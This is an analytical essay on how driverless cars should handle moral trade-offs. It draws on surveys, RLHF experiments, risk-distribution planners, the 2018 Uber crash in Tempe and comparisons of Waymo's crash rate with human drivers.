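The philosopher John Harris would call it outrageous to let people's preferences determine who dies, even if the surveys were perfect and everybody agreed. Large majorities have held views about women and other races that we now consider deeply wrong.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, quote Harris but think he goes too far. Ethical theories disagree, and they too rest partly on intuitions, those of a few philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues propose that policymakers first discard survey results that reflect prejudice or the wording of a question. Policymakers would then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories and give most weight to the preferences that several theories support.

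Saving the greater number does fairly well on this test. Utilitarians favour it because it does the most good. A follower of John Rawls, who imagines not knowing which of the people involved she will be, would favour it too. If a car can save either five people or one, her chance of survival is 5/6 when it saves the five, but only 1/2 when it tosses a coin. Kantians are more doubtful, especially if the car has to swerve into someone who was not in danger. A preference for saving women fails the test, since none of these theories supports it. The theories disagree about age. Utilitarians would save the young because they have more life ahead of them, while Kantians would refuse to make the comparison.

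Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no method for resolving cases like this. Paulo and Kirchmair suggest using human rights as a tie-breaker, which would exclude age as a criterion because most legal systems ban age discrimination. Hölzer replies that such a tie-breaker can rule out some policies without identifying the right one.

The method also depends heavily on the screening. Savulescu and colleagues thought the Moral Machine data probably reflected robust preferences, partly because visitors gave similar answers whether they relied on pictures or text. That comparison could not have shown how answers would change with a third option, since neither group was offered one.

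Savulescu and colleagues reject letting every owner choose their car's rule, even though this would make agreement unnecessary. They argue that people would set their cars to protect their own families and people like themselves, which would leave everybody at greater risk.

### The surveys as forecasts

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), who worked on the Moral Machine, defend this kind of research. They start from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a society can most easily shape a technology while it is new, when people know least about its effects. They therefore want researchers to put people in simulated futures and measure their reactions. They present their own driverless car studies as an early example and wish somebody had done the same for social media.

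They write that these studies led to policy recommendations and influenced legislation, but concede that the effect of such research is hard to measure because companies rarely disclose how they use it. They also accept that participants may be bad at predicting how they would react to an unfamiliar technology.

This is a good defence of surveys as forecasts, since a regulator who refuses to give children priority would like to know how angry people will be when a car hits a child. But this defence doesn't answer Harris, because a correct forecast of public anger doesn't show that the anger is justified.

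The defence also supports surveying people again after release. Researchers can now question people in San Francisco who ride in driverless cars or share the streets with them. Awad and colleagues expected preferences to change once the cars had killed real people. A first rule can therefore reasonably draw on a survey from before release, but that survey is a poor reason to make the rule permanent.

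Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, regard the Moral Machine project as an obstacle to acceptance of driverless cars. That is at least plausible, since the project invited millions of people to picture these cars killing someone.

### Training a car on human judgements

Engineers could also try to train a car on people's judgements without writing down a rule. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tested this in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they prefer, and the main program learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

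Their program takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, and it must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios, used 160 for training and kept 40 for testing. They described each scenario with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. The reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

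1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the score. If A scores one point higher than B, for instance, the model expects people to prefer A 73 per cent of the time. These learned scores made up 70 per cent of the program's reward, and fixed safety constraints made up the rest.

Mbrice and colleagues then compared the program's choices with a utilitarian answer key and found that they matched in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When they removed the human feedback and trained the program directly on a reward they had designed, the match rose to 90.3 per cent. They report that the people giving feedback had rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked steering harm towards someone new, and they conclude that the program learned ethics as people practise it.

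The evidence for that conclusion is very weak. Only two people, both from a college population, gave the feedback. The program never swerved left, although this was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent on the full set. Mbrice and colleagues attribute part of the result to a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the feedback. The answer key is also odd, because it minimises casualties only among pedestrians, whereas a utilitarian would count the passengers too.

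The paper also included a "Kantian" version, in which the correct answer was always to stay on course. The program learned this easily, but Mbrice and colleagues treat it only as a check that the training worked.

A larger group of raters would give more reliable scores but would not remove the disagreement. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, a well-trained reward model would score A about 0.4 points higher. The finished program always takes the highest-scoring action, so it would choose A every time, and the 40 per cent would have no influence. Training on human judgements therefore amounts to a majority vote among the people the company recruits, and it is harder to inspect than an ordinary vote.

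### Treating the question as politics

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) bases his call for a political compromise on a distinction between moral and political philosophy. He describes moral philosophy as being about how individuals should act, and political philosophy as being about what arrangements a society should adopt when its members disagree, as they do about driverless cars.

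He is mainly interested in ordinary driving, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning left across traffic. Suppose that slowing down at such crosswalks adds three seconds each time, and that a city's driverless cars pass a million of them a day. Passengers would lose about 830 hours in total every day. If slowing down prevents one serious injury a month, the city is giving up nearly three years of its passengers' time to prevent each injury.

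No ethical theory determines whether this is too much. A utilitarian would first have to put a value on people's time, and a Kantian has no obvious way to derive a number. A survey would produce one, but it would probably depend on whether the question mentioned the three seconds or the three years. One driver slowing down hardly affects the city, but a setting for a whole fleet is in effect a traffic policy. As Himmelreich wrote for general readers, a city or society has to agree on answers to such questions.

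Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think he should have gone further. They distinguish moral questions, which are about what I should do regarding other people's interests, from political questions, which are about what we should do regarding our shared ends and the means we have to achieve them. A human driver whose brakes fail faces a moral question, while a legislature regulating a fleet faces a political one, whether its rules cover emergencies or ordinary traffic.

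Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should ask which rules best serve the community's general ends, rather than look for the morally correct algorithm or simply follow the majority's moral intuitions. Lawmakers should treat people's moral convictions as facts to take into account. For example, a community that wants to reduce road deaths might require cars to put pedestrians first in most situations, because pedestrians are more fragile. They think this favours no group over another, since everyone both walks and rides at times. They would apply one set of rules to every driverless car in a territory, and they would rather have citizens deliberate with experts at conferences than answer surveys about crashes.

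A great advantage of this approach is that legislatures already use it. They set speed limits without agreeing on how many hours of travel are worth a life, and they can change the limits later.

But the claim that everyone takes turns is not quite true. Some people cycle every day and never use a robotaxi, and young children use the pavement but don't drive. If most voters in a town rank speed above safety, rules that serve the town's ends may put these people at greater risk. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow others to criticise such a ranking as immoral, but they don't think that debate is the legislators' job. They also don't settle how a community should discover and rank its ends, and most of the disagreement would arise there.

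The cyclists in that town can reasonably ask for more than proof that the rule served the majority's ends efficiently. If lawmakers give them reasons they could accept, the result is a moral basis in the modest sense, as Himmelreich's compromise is.

### What could be settled before release

People won't agree on an ethical theory in time for it to guide decisions about driverless cars. Surveys can't substitute for that agreement, because the answers depend on how the questions are worded and don't settle how much weight each preference should have.

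A partial rule for unavoidable collisions looks achievable. Hardly anyone objects to putting people before animals, and there is wide support for ignoring sex and social status. Hölzer would add that the car should normally brake and not swerve, because it can't predict well enough what will happen if it leaves its lane. This fits the preference for staying on course that Paulo and colleagues found, but it conflicts with the preference for saving more lives when five people are ahead and one is to the side. A legislature or a company would have to choose between the two, and many people would think it had chosen wrongly.

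Publicly justifying everyday risk trade-offs is easier still, because a company can publish its reasons without first persuading everybody. Critics can reject its reasons for taking three seconds at a crosswalk only once they have seen them.

Provisional rules are better than either delaying the cars until people agree or releasing them with no stated rule. Before release, a company or regulator would publish the rule and its reasons, name who can change it and set a date for review. Delay would make sense if more time were likely to end the disagreement, but the surveys since 2015 give little sign that it will, and some of the relevant experience can come only from cars on the road. Disagreement doesn't justify leaving the rule unstated, because the cars will treat people in some particular way regardless.

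The conditions for release have to include the review because, as the Collingridge dilemma suggests, rules become harder to change once large fleets and businesses depend on them. Some requirements should not be provisional, though, because a rule that gave less protection to people of one race would wrong them from the first day, even if it were due for review in two years.

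## Whether safety criteria already contain moral choices

Critics object that structural safety criteria, which seem to avoid the disagreement about ethics, only look neutral. Whoever applies them has to decide how much risk to accept for faster traffic, who may bear that risk, and whose behaviour the car has to expect. If these are moral choices, a company that releases its cars on safety grounds alone has already made them.

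### Following distance and traffic flow

The minimum following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) depends on how hard engineers assume the rear car will brake. In the earlier example at 72 km/h, raising that figure from 4 to 6 m/s² cut the gap from 43 metres to 24. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour at the lower figure and 2,500 at the higher. Commuters would notice the extra capacity, but on a wet road the shorter gap may not be enough to prevent a collision, and if the vehicle in front is a motorcycle, its rider will suffer most of the harm.

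The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either figure. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the definition of a safe distance to any pair of assumed "braking profiles", one for each car, and the proof that the cars won't collide holds for every pair. Engineers could therefore prove that a gap of 43 metres or one of 24 metres is safe, depending on the braking they assume. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, says the rear car should need only comfortable braking, not emergency braking, so passengers' comfort also helps determine which gap counts as safe.

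*SEIDM* (2026) proposes a model for following other cars and tests it in simulated traffic. Raising a setting called r from 0 to 1 cut the spacing between vehicles from about 103 metres to 76 and increased traffic flow by 34.6 per cent, from 925 to 1,244 vehicles an hour, but it also made emergency braking more abrupt. The paper calls settings between 0.4 and 0.8 balanced and higher ones "efficiency-priority". It also reports that the model's braking stays well within the limits of ISO 15622, a standard for adaptive cruise control. A designer can apparently comply with such a standard and still have a lot of room to choose between higher traffic flow and gentler braking.

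Assumptions like these also affect which crashes count against a company. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes four models of how a safe car would respond to danger. One, based on a United Nations regulation, reacts after 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², while another builds up to 7.59 m/s². Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in 14 metres ahead, and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. The first model needs about 12 metres to avoid a crash, so a tester who used it would fail a car that crashed. If the model reacted just as quickly but braked at only 4 m/s², it would need 16 metres, and the tester would class the same crash as unavoidable.

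The inventors of RSS propose leaving these values to regulators. They would then be publicly accountable for the choice, but would still have to decide how much danger people should accept for the sake of traffic flow.

### The same total, different victims

Two fleets can cause the same total harm and distribute it very differently. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that makes the distribution explicit. For each path the car could take, it calculates the risk to each road user as

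R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated H from US crash records. It represents the chance of a serious injury, and it rises with the sudden change in a person's velocity. When road user A collides with road user B, the change for A is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (their relative speed)

where m stands for mass. If a car of 1,800 kg runs into a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, at a relative speed of 5 m/s, her velocity changes by 4.8 m/s and the car's by 0.24 m/s. The researchers deliberately leave out age and sex, and they decline to judge whether death is worse than a permanent disability. Those are sensible decisions, but crash records could not have made them.

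The planner combines five principles:

- **Total risk:** keep the average risk to all road users low.
- **Equality:** keep the average difference in risk between each pair of road users small.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** keep the greatest harm that anyone could suffer small, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility because of their mass.
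- **Maximum acceptable risk:** don't take a path above a fixed level of risk if there is an alternative below it.

The first four each have a weight and together make up the risk penalty. The planner adds penalties for lost time and discomfort and picks the path with the lowest total. If no acceptable path exists, it drops the time and discomfort penalties and chooses by risk alone.

The table gives invented risks for three ways of passing a cyclist and applies the first two principles.

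| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass close | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Pass wide | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Pass close but slowly | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The first two paths have the same total risk, although the cyclist's risk is more than twice as high on the first. Passing close but slowly has the lowest total risk, but the cyclist still bears most of it. On these figures, the planner chooses that path if equality has less than a quarter of the weight of total risk, and otherwise passes wide. Testing the brakes or sensors could not show which weight is right.

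Even the arithmetic can involve a hidden moral choice. In their preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users but don't divide the discount for responsibility. With three road users and a discount of one half, these two terms together would reward the car for putting the culprit in more danger, which the researchers say they want to prevent. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would correct this.

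The researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads in the United States, Europe and China and others written to be dangerous. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in the car because a collision hurts them more.

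This is good evidence that a planner can shift risk between groups without making passengers much worse off, but weaker evidence that the ethical planner prevents injuries. In the crashes that happened in the simulations, the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of crashes. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users didn't react to the car. They gave the remaining principles equal weights only as an example, and think the weights should come from a social consensus.

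Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. When a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner has the intended path, but the other driver doesn't know it. They also say that the planner leaves out differences in how badly a collision would harm each side, which seems mistaken, since its harm formula depends on mass. According to their summary, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticises the planner for taking some principles out of context and combining principles that can directly conflict. The example above shows such a conflict, between total risk and equality. The planner resolves it with a weight, which is clear and consistent but still needs a justification.

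*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies the first three principles to a car that learns by trial and error. The program is designed to maximize reward while keeping a measure of risk below a limit. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risk to other people was 0.071 when the measure counted everyone's risk and 0.099 when it counted only the car's own. Without any such measure, it was 0.398. The car's own risk was also lowest when the measure counted everyone's risk, at 0.029 against 0.041 when it counted only the car's. This second result is encouraging but not robust, because under the loosest limit the car's own risk was lower when the measure counted only that risk.

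On a narrow road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the version whose risk measure counted everyone stayed behind a cyclist, while the version without a risk measure tried to overtake. But the ordinary reward contains value judgements too. The program earns 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road, so it gains no points by driving off the road to avoid a pedestrian. Li and Okhrin present the points as part of a reward for safe and efficient driving, and leave future designers to decide whether the risk measure should give pedestrians and cyclists extra protection.

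### May a company put its passengers first?

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that a company may not program its cars to favour their occupants systematically. He expects richer people to switch to driverless cars first, while poorer people continue to drive themselves. If the cars always protected their occupants, the rich would in effect be buying safety by making people who couldn't afford the cars less safe. He therefore proposes that companies distribute risks as equally as possible, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason, so his principle doesn't require making some people less safe just to achieve equality. He also thinks pedestrians and cyclists may deserve extra protection, because they impose little risk on others.

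In one of Berkey's examples, a small car with two people in it has stopped across a country road, and a driverless SUV can't stop in time. If the SUV stays in its lane, it will almost certainly kill the car's passenger. If it hits a concrete wall, its own occupant has a 2 per cent chance of dying and a 30 per cent chance of serious injury. If it crosses to the far shoulder, its occupant faces little danger, but an oncoming truck will probably swerve and hit the small car. On Berkey's figures, crossing to the shoulder leads to about 1.26 expected deaths, compared with 0.02 for hitting the wall.

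The SUV that crosses to the shoulder may not touch another vehicle. A criterion based on the crashes a fleet is involved in would then make the SUV's most dangerous choice look like its safest. A regulator could reduce this problem by also investigating crashes that a driverless car may have caused without being involved.

Berkey considers the objection that manufacturers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants but endanger people in smaller cars. He replies that this is troubling too, and that people overlook it because they are used to thinking of safer products as good for everyone. A harder objection is that driverless cars that put their passengers first might still be safer for everybody than human drivers. Berkey concedes that we should accept such cars if the only alternative were the present situation. But he doubts that it is, since people who understood how safe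 driverless cars were might buy them even if the cars didn't give passengers priority.

Berkey's argument has less force for robotaxis if rides become cheap. He accepts that if everyone had roughly equal access to driverless cars, their users could claim some priority over people who chose to drive themselves. That would not justify putting passengers ahead of pedestrians. He also argues that no company may be the first to sell cars that favour their occupants, but that once one has done so, the others may probably follow, because holding back would no longer make a difference. The principle therefore gives little guidance to any company except the first, and is a good argument for a legal rule, which Berkey would prefer.

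### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's system responded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

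| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
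| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its recent positions with a typical goal for that kind of object. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for instance, was normally to continue along it. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared. It assigned no goal to unknown objects or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. If the software had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her movement.

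Uber had good reason to expect such pedestrians. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions. The company trained its operators to deal with them. In effect, it relied on the operators to protect people its software did not account for.

The delay in braking was also deliberate. When the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s², or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within those limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car would slow gradually rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no hazard.

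By a rough calculation, with no delay and brakes that responded at once, the car would still have hit at about 35 mph instead of the actual 39, because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

The decision when to brake depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let F be the cost of braking hard for nothing and M the cost of failing to brake for a real person. If p is the probability that somebody is there, the car should brake when

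p > F / (F + M).

If failing to brake for a person is 999 times as bad as braking for no one, the car should brake once the probability that a person is there exceeds 0.1 per cent. Waiting until a person is more likely than not to be there would mean treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

False alarms matter because hard braking can injure passengers or cause a crash behind. Other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times since September 2016. Uber may also have had less respectable motives. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relays a report, based on two anonymous sources at Uber, that the company had made the system less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cites a journalist's account that Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides by the end of the year. In its findings, the NTSB mentions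 only the worry about false alarms. It accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber for combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften an impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

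The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. It would therefore be misleading to attribute her death to a hidden moral theory. Ordinary engineering also fixed much of the problem. By September 2018, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to expect people to cross anywhere. When Uber ran the new software on the data from the crash, the software began to brake more than four seconds before the moment of impact.

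A defender of structural criteria can therefore say, largely correctly, that Uber needed better criteria, not moral philosophy. But a test catches such a fault only if somebody has decided that the car must protect people who cross in the wrong place. An engineer who considered only pedestrians who crossed legally could have passed the same software.

### Speed limits, bridges and disclosure

The best reply to the neutrality objection is that all engineering involves value judgements. Geisslinger and colleagues themselves point out that speed limits and rules on following distance implicitly weigh risk against traffic flow. Bridge standards also weigh risk, in this case against cost. A bridge built to survive a 1-in-100-year flood has a 63 per cent chance of meeting a larger one during a century of use. Designing it for a 1-in-1,000-year flood lowers that chance to about 10 per cent but costs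 more. The public bodies that choose between these standards are deciding how much to spend on safety, and nobody makes them settle on an ethical theory before the bridge opens. On this view, a maker of driverless cars, like a bridge builder, owes the public disclosure of the important choices and review by somebody competent.

This reply defeats the demand for a full ethical theory. If philosophers had to agree on the value judgements in a product's design before it could be released, people could not have bridges, medicines or ordinary cars.

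But under this comparison, companies also have obligations. Anyone can read a speed limit, and engineers outside the project can look up a bridge standard and argue that it is too low. A company that keeps its cars' following distances and braking thresholds secret falls short of ordinary engineering practice. Software also changes much faster than a bridge. A company could shorten its whole fleet's following distance overnight, so one review before release would not be enough.

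Disclosure could have made a difference in Tempe. Uber could have been required to state before testing that its software did not allow for people crossing between junctions, that it would delay emergency braking by one second, and that it would not brake hard when braking could only soften an impact. Almost any independent reviewer would have objected, whatever their moral theory. But someone has to check what companies disclose. The NTSB found that Arizona required a written statement of compliance from companies testing cars with nobody inside but had no process for checking its accuracy. Uber did not have to submit one because it had an operator in the car.

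Reviewers need reasons as well as numbers. If a company discloses that its cars assume braking of 6 m/s², a reviewer will ask why it did not choose 4, which would require a longer gap. The company might answer that the shorter gap lets the road carry a thousand more cars an hour, and that its cars use the longer gap when the road is wet. In making this engineering argument, the company also claims that the remaining danger is acceptable to impose on the people in front. Publicly justifying risk trade-offs consists of giving such reasons, though a company may prefer not to call this ethics.

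The reply therefore supports releasing cars without an agreed moral theory, but only by accepting that release needs a moral justification of the most modest kind. It also gives a reason to require that justification before release, since the company already knows its settings and a crash record may not show who bears the risk. Companies can fairly ask to keep some details confidential, partly because pedestrians or other drivers might exploit them. They could give the exact thresholds to a reviewer and publish the rest, including how their software divides risk between passengers and people outside the car, and which people the designers assumed the car would not meet.

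## Whether driverless cars have proved safer

The argument from delay depends on driverless cars being safer than human drivers. Nearly all the evidence that they are comes from one company, Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo (2026), an update covering the first 220 million miles, gave almost the same percentages.

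The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, so luck may have played a part. But even if the cars' true rate would normally lead to nine serious crashes over this distance, which would make a count as low as three rather surprising, that would still be about 85 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had.

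| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Difference in serious crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −90% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −100% |

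Driverless cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, since human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten.

People outside the cars also seem to be safer. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, when human drivers would have been in 93. They were in nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65 for human drivers, and eight that injured motorcyclists, compared with 43. On these figures, the fleet meets the condition that risk should not rise for either pedestrians or cyclists, counted separately.

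Passengers appear to gain more than people in other vehicles. Crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags went off were 95 per cent rarer than in the human benchmark. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those in which only another vehicle's airbags went off, which were about 56 per cent rarer. This difference doesn't show that the software favours its passengers, because 34 of the roughly 80 airbag crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and when somebody drives into the back of a Waymo, it is usually the other car's front airbags that go off.

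### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts the vehicles in each crash rather than the crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo calculates its own crash rate the second way. Because an average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, comparing that rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

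The comparison then corrects for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that human drivers never report. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage slightly.

Finally, Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Busy central streets, where robotaxis spend a lot of time, have more crashes per mile than suburbs. It can't make a similar adjustment for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow.

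The method leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data don't include vehicles that weren't in contact with anything. It would therefore miss a crash like the one Berkey's SUV causes.

The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Lundgren wanted a comparison with human drivers in better-equipped vehicles, which a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly provides. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

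Waymo has an interest in the result, but other researchers can download the crash list and match it with the reports that federal rules require. The mileage is harder to check, though Waymo's figure would have to be more than five times the true one to account for the whole difference in injury crashes. David Zipper was still unconvinced in January 2026 (*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* took the opposite view, but it reported the concern that the figures would be more credible if they came from somebody else and that "no one else has picked up the baton".

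### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers read the companies' crash reports and counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adding estimated unreported crashes to the human total. They excluded, for example, a car that scraped its underside entering a car park. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars.

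From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 crashes of this kind, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
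| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's crash rate there would have been 48 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

The two studies disagree about how often human drivers crash in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, which a correction for unreported crashes would raise only to about 1.9. Much of the gap probably comes from geography. Their IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars usually drive. Using 1.9 for all of Waymo's San Francisco miles would reduce its overall advantage in injury crashes from 82 to about 71 per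 cent. That would be unfair to Waymo, since its cars spend little time in the suburbs, but it shows that Waymo has a clear advantage with either benchmark.

The study provides much less reassurance about cyclists, and so far the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for them comes from the company itself. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 62 per cent lower to almost four times as high. The companies also have to report very minor contact with cyclists, which human drivers seldom report.

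Another complication is that 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19 per cent involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45 per cent of those with passengers. If the empty cars had carried passengers who got hurt as often as those in the other cars, Waymo's injury rate would, by a rough calculation, still have been about 74 per cent lower than the human rate. Having nobody in the car to injure is also a real benefit, unless robotaxis add so many empty miles that the extra traffic cancels it out.

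Teoh and colleagues were much less satisfied with the federal data. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The database held 1,692 records of only 977 incidents, because companies filed updates and duplicates. Companies had blacked out part, and sometimes all, of nearly every description. The researchers concluded that reading reports by hand can't continue as fleets grow. They want one main record for each crash, a standard scale for injuries, and compulsory monthly mileage reports for each place. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

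### Why deaths are harder to judge

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet can go a long way without one. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, the chance that a fleet exactly as dangerous would cover n miles without a death is

e^(−rn).

If a fleet averages r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. Dividing 3 by the human death rate per mile therefore gives the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock put this at 275 million miles in 2016.

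The US had 36,640 road deaths over about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, a rate of 1.11 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 270 million miles, and Waymo had driven 271.3 million by the end of June.

But those miles included a death. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, a Tesla doing about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. The Waymo was clearly not to blame, but the figures for human drivers also include those who were stopped at red lights, so leaving this crash out would bias the comparison. With one death, a fleet needs about 430 million miles to reach the same level of confidence.

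The national rate is also a poor match for city driving without freeways. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a better comparison. In their four areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

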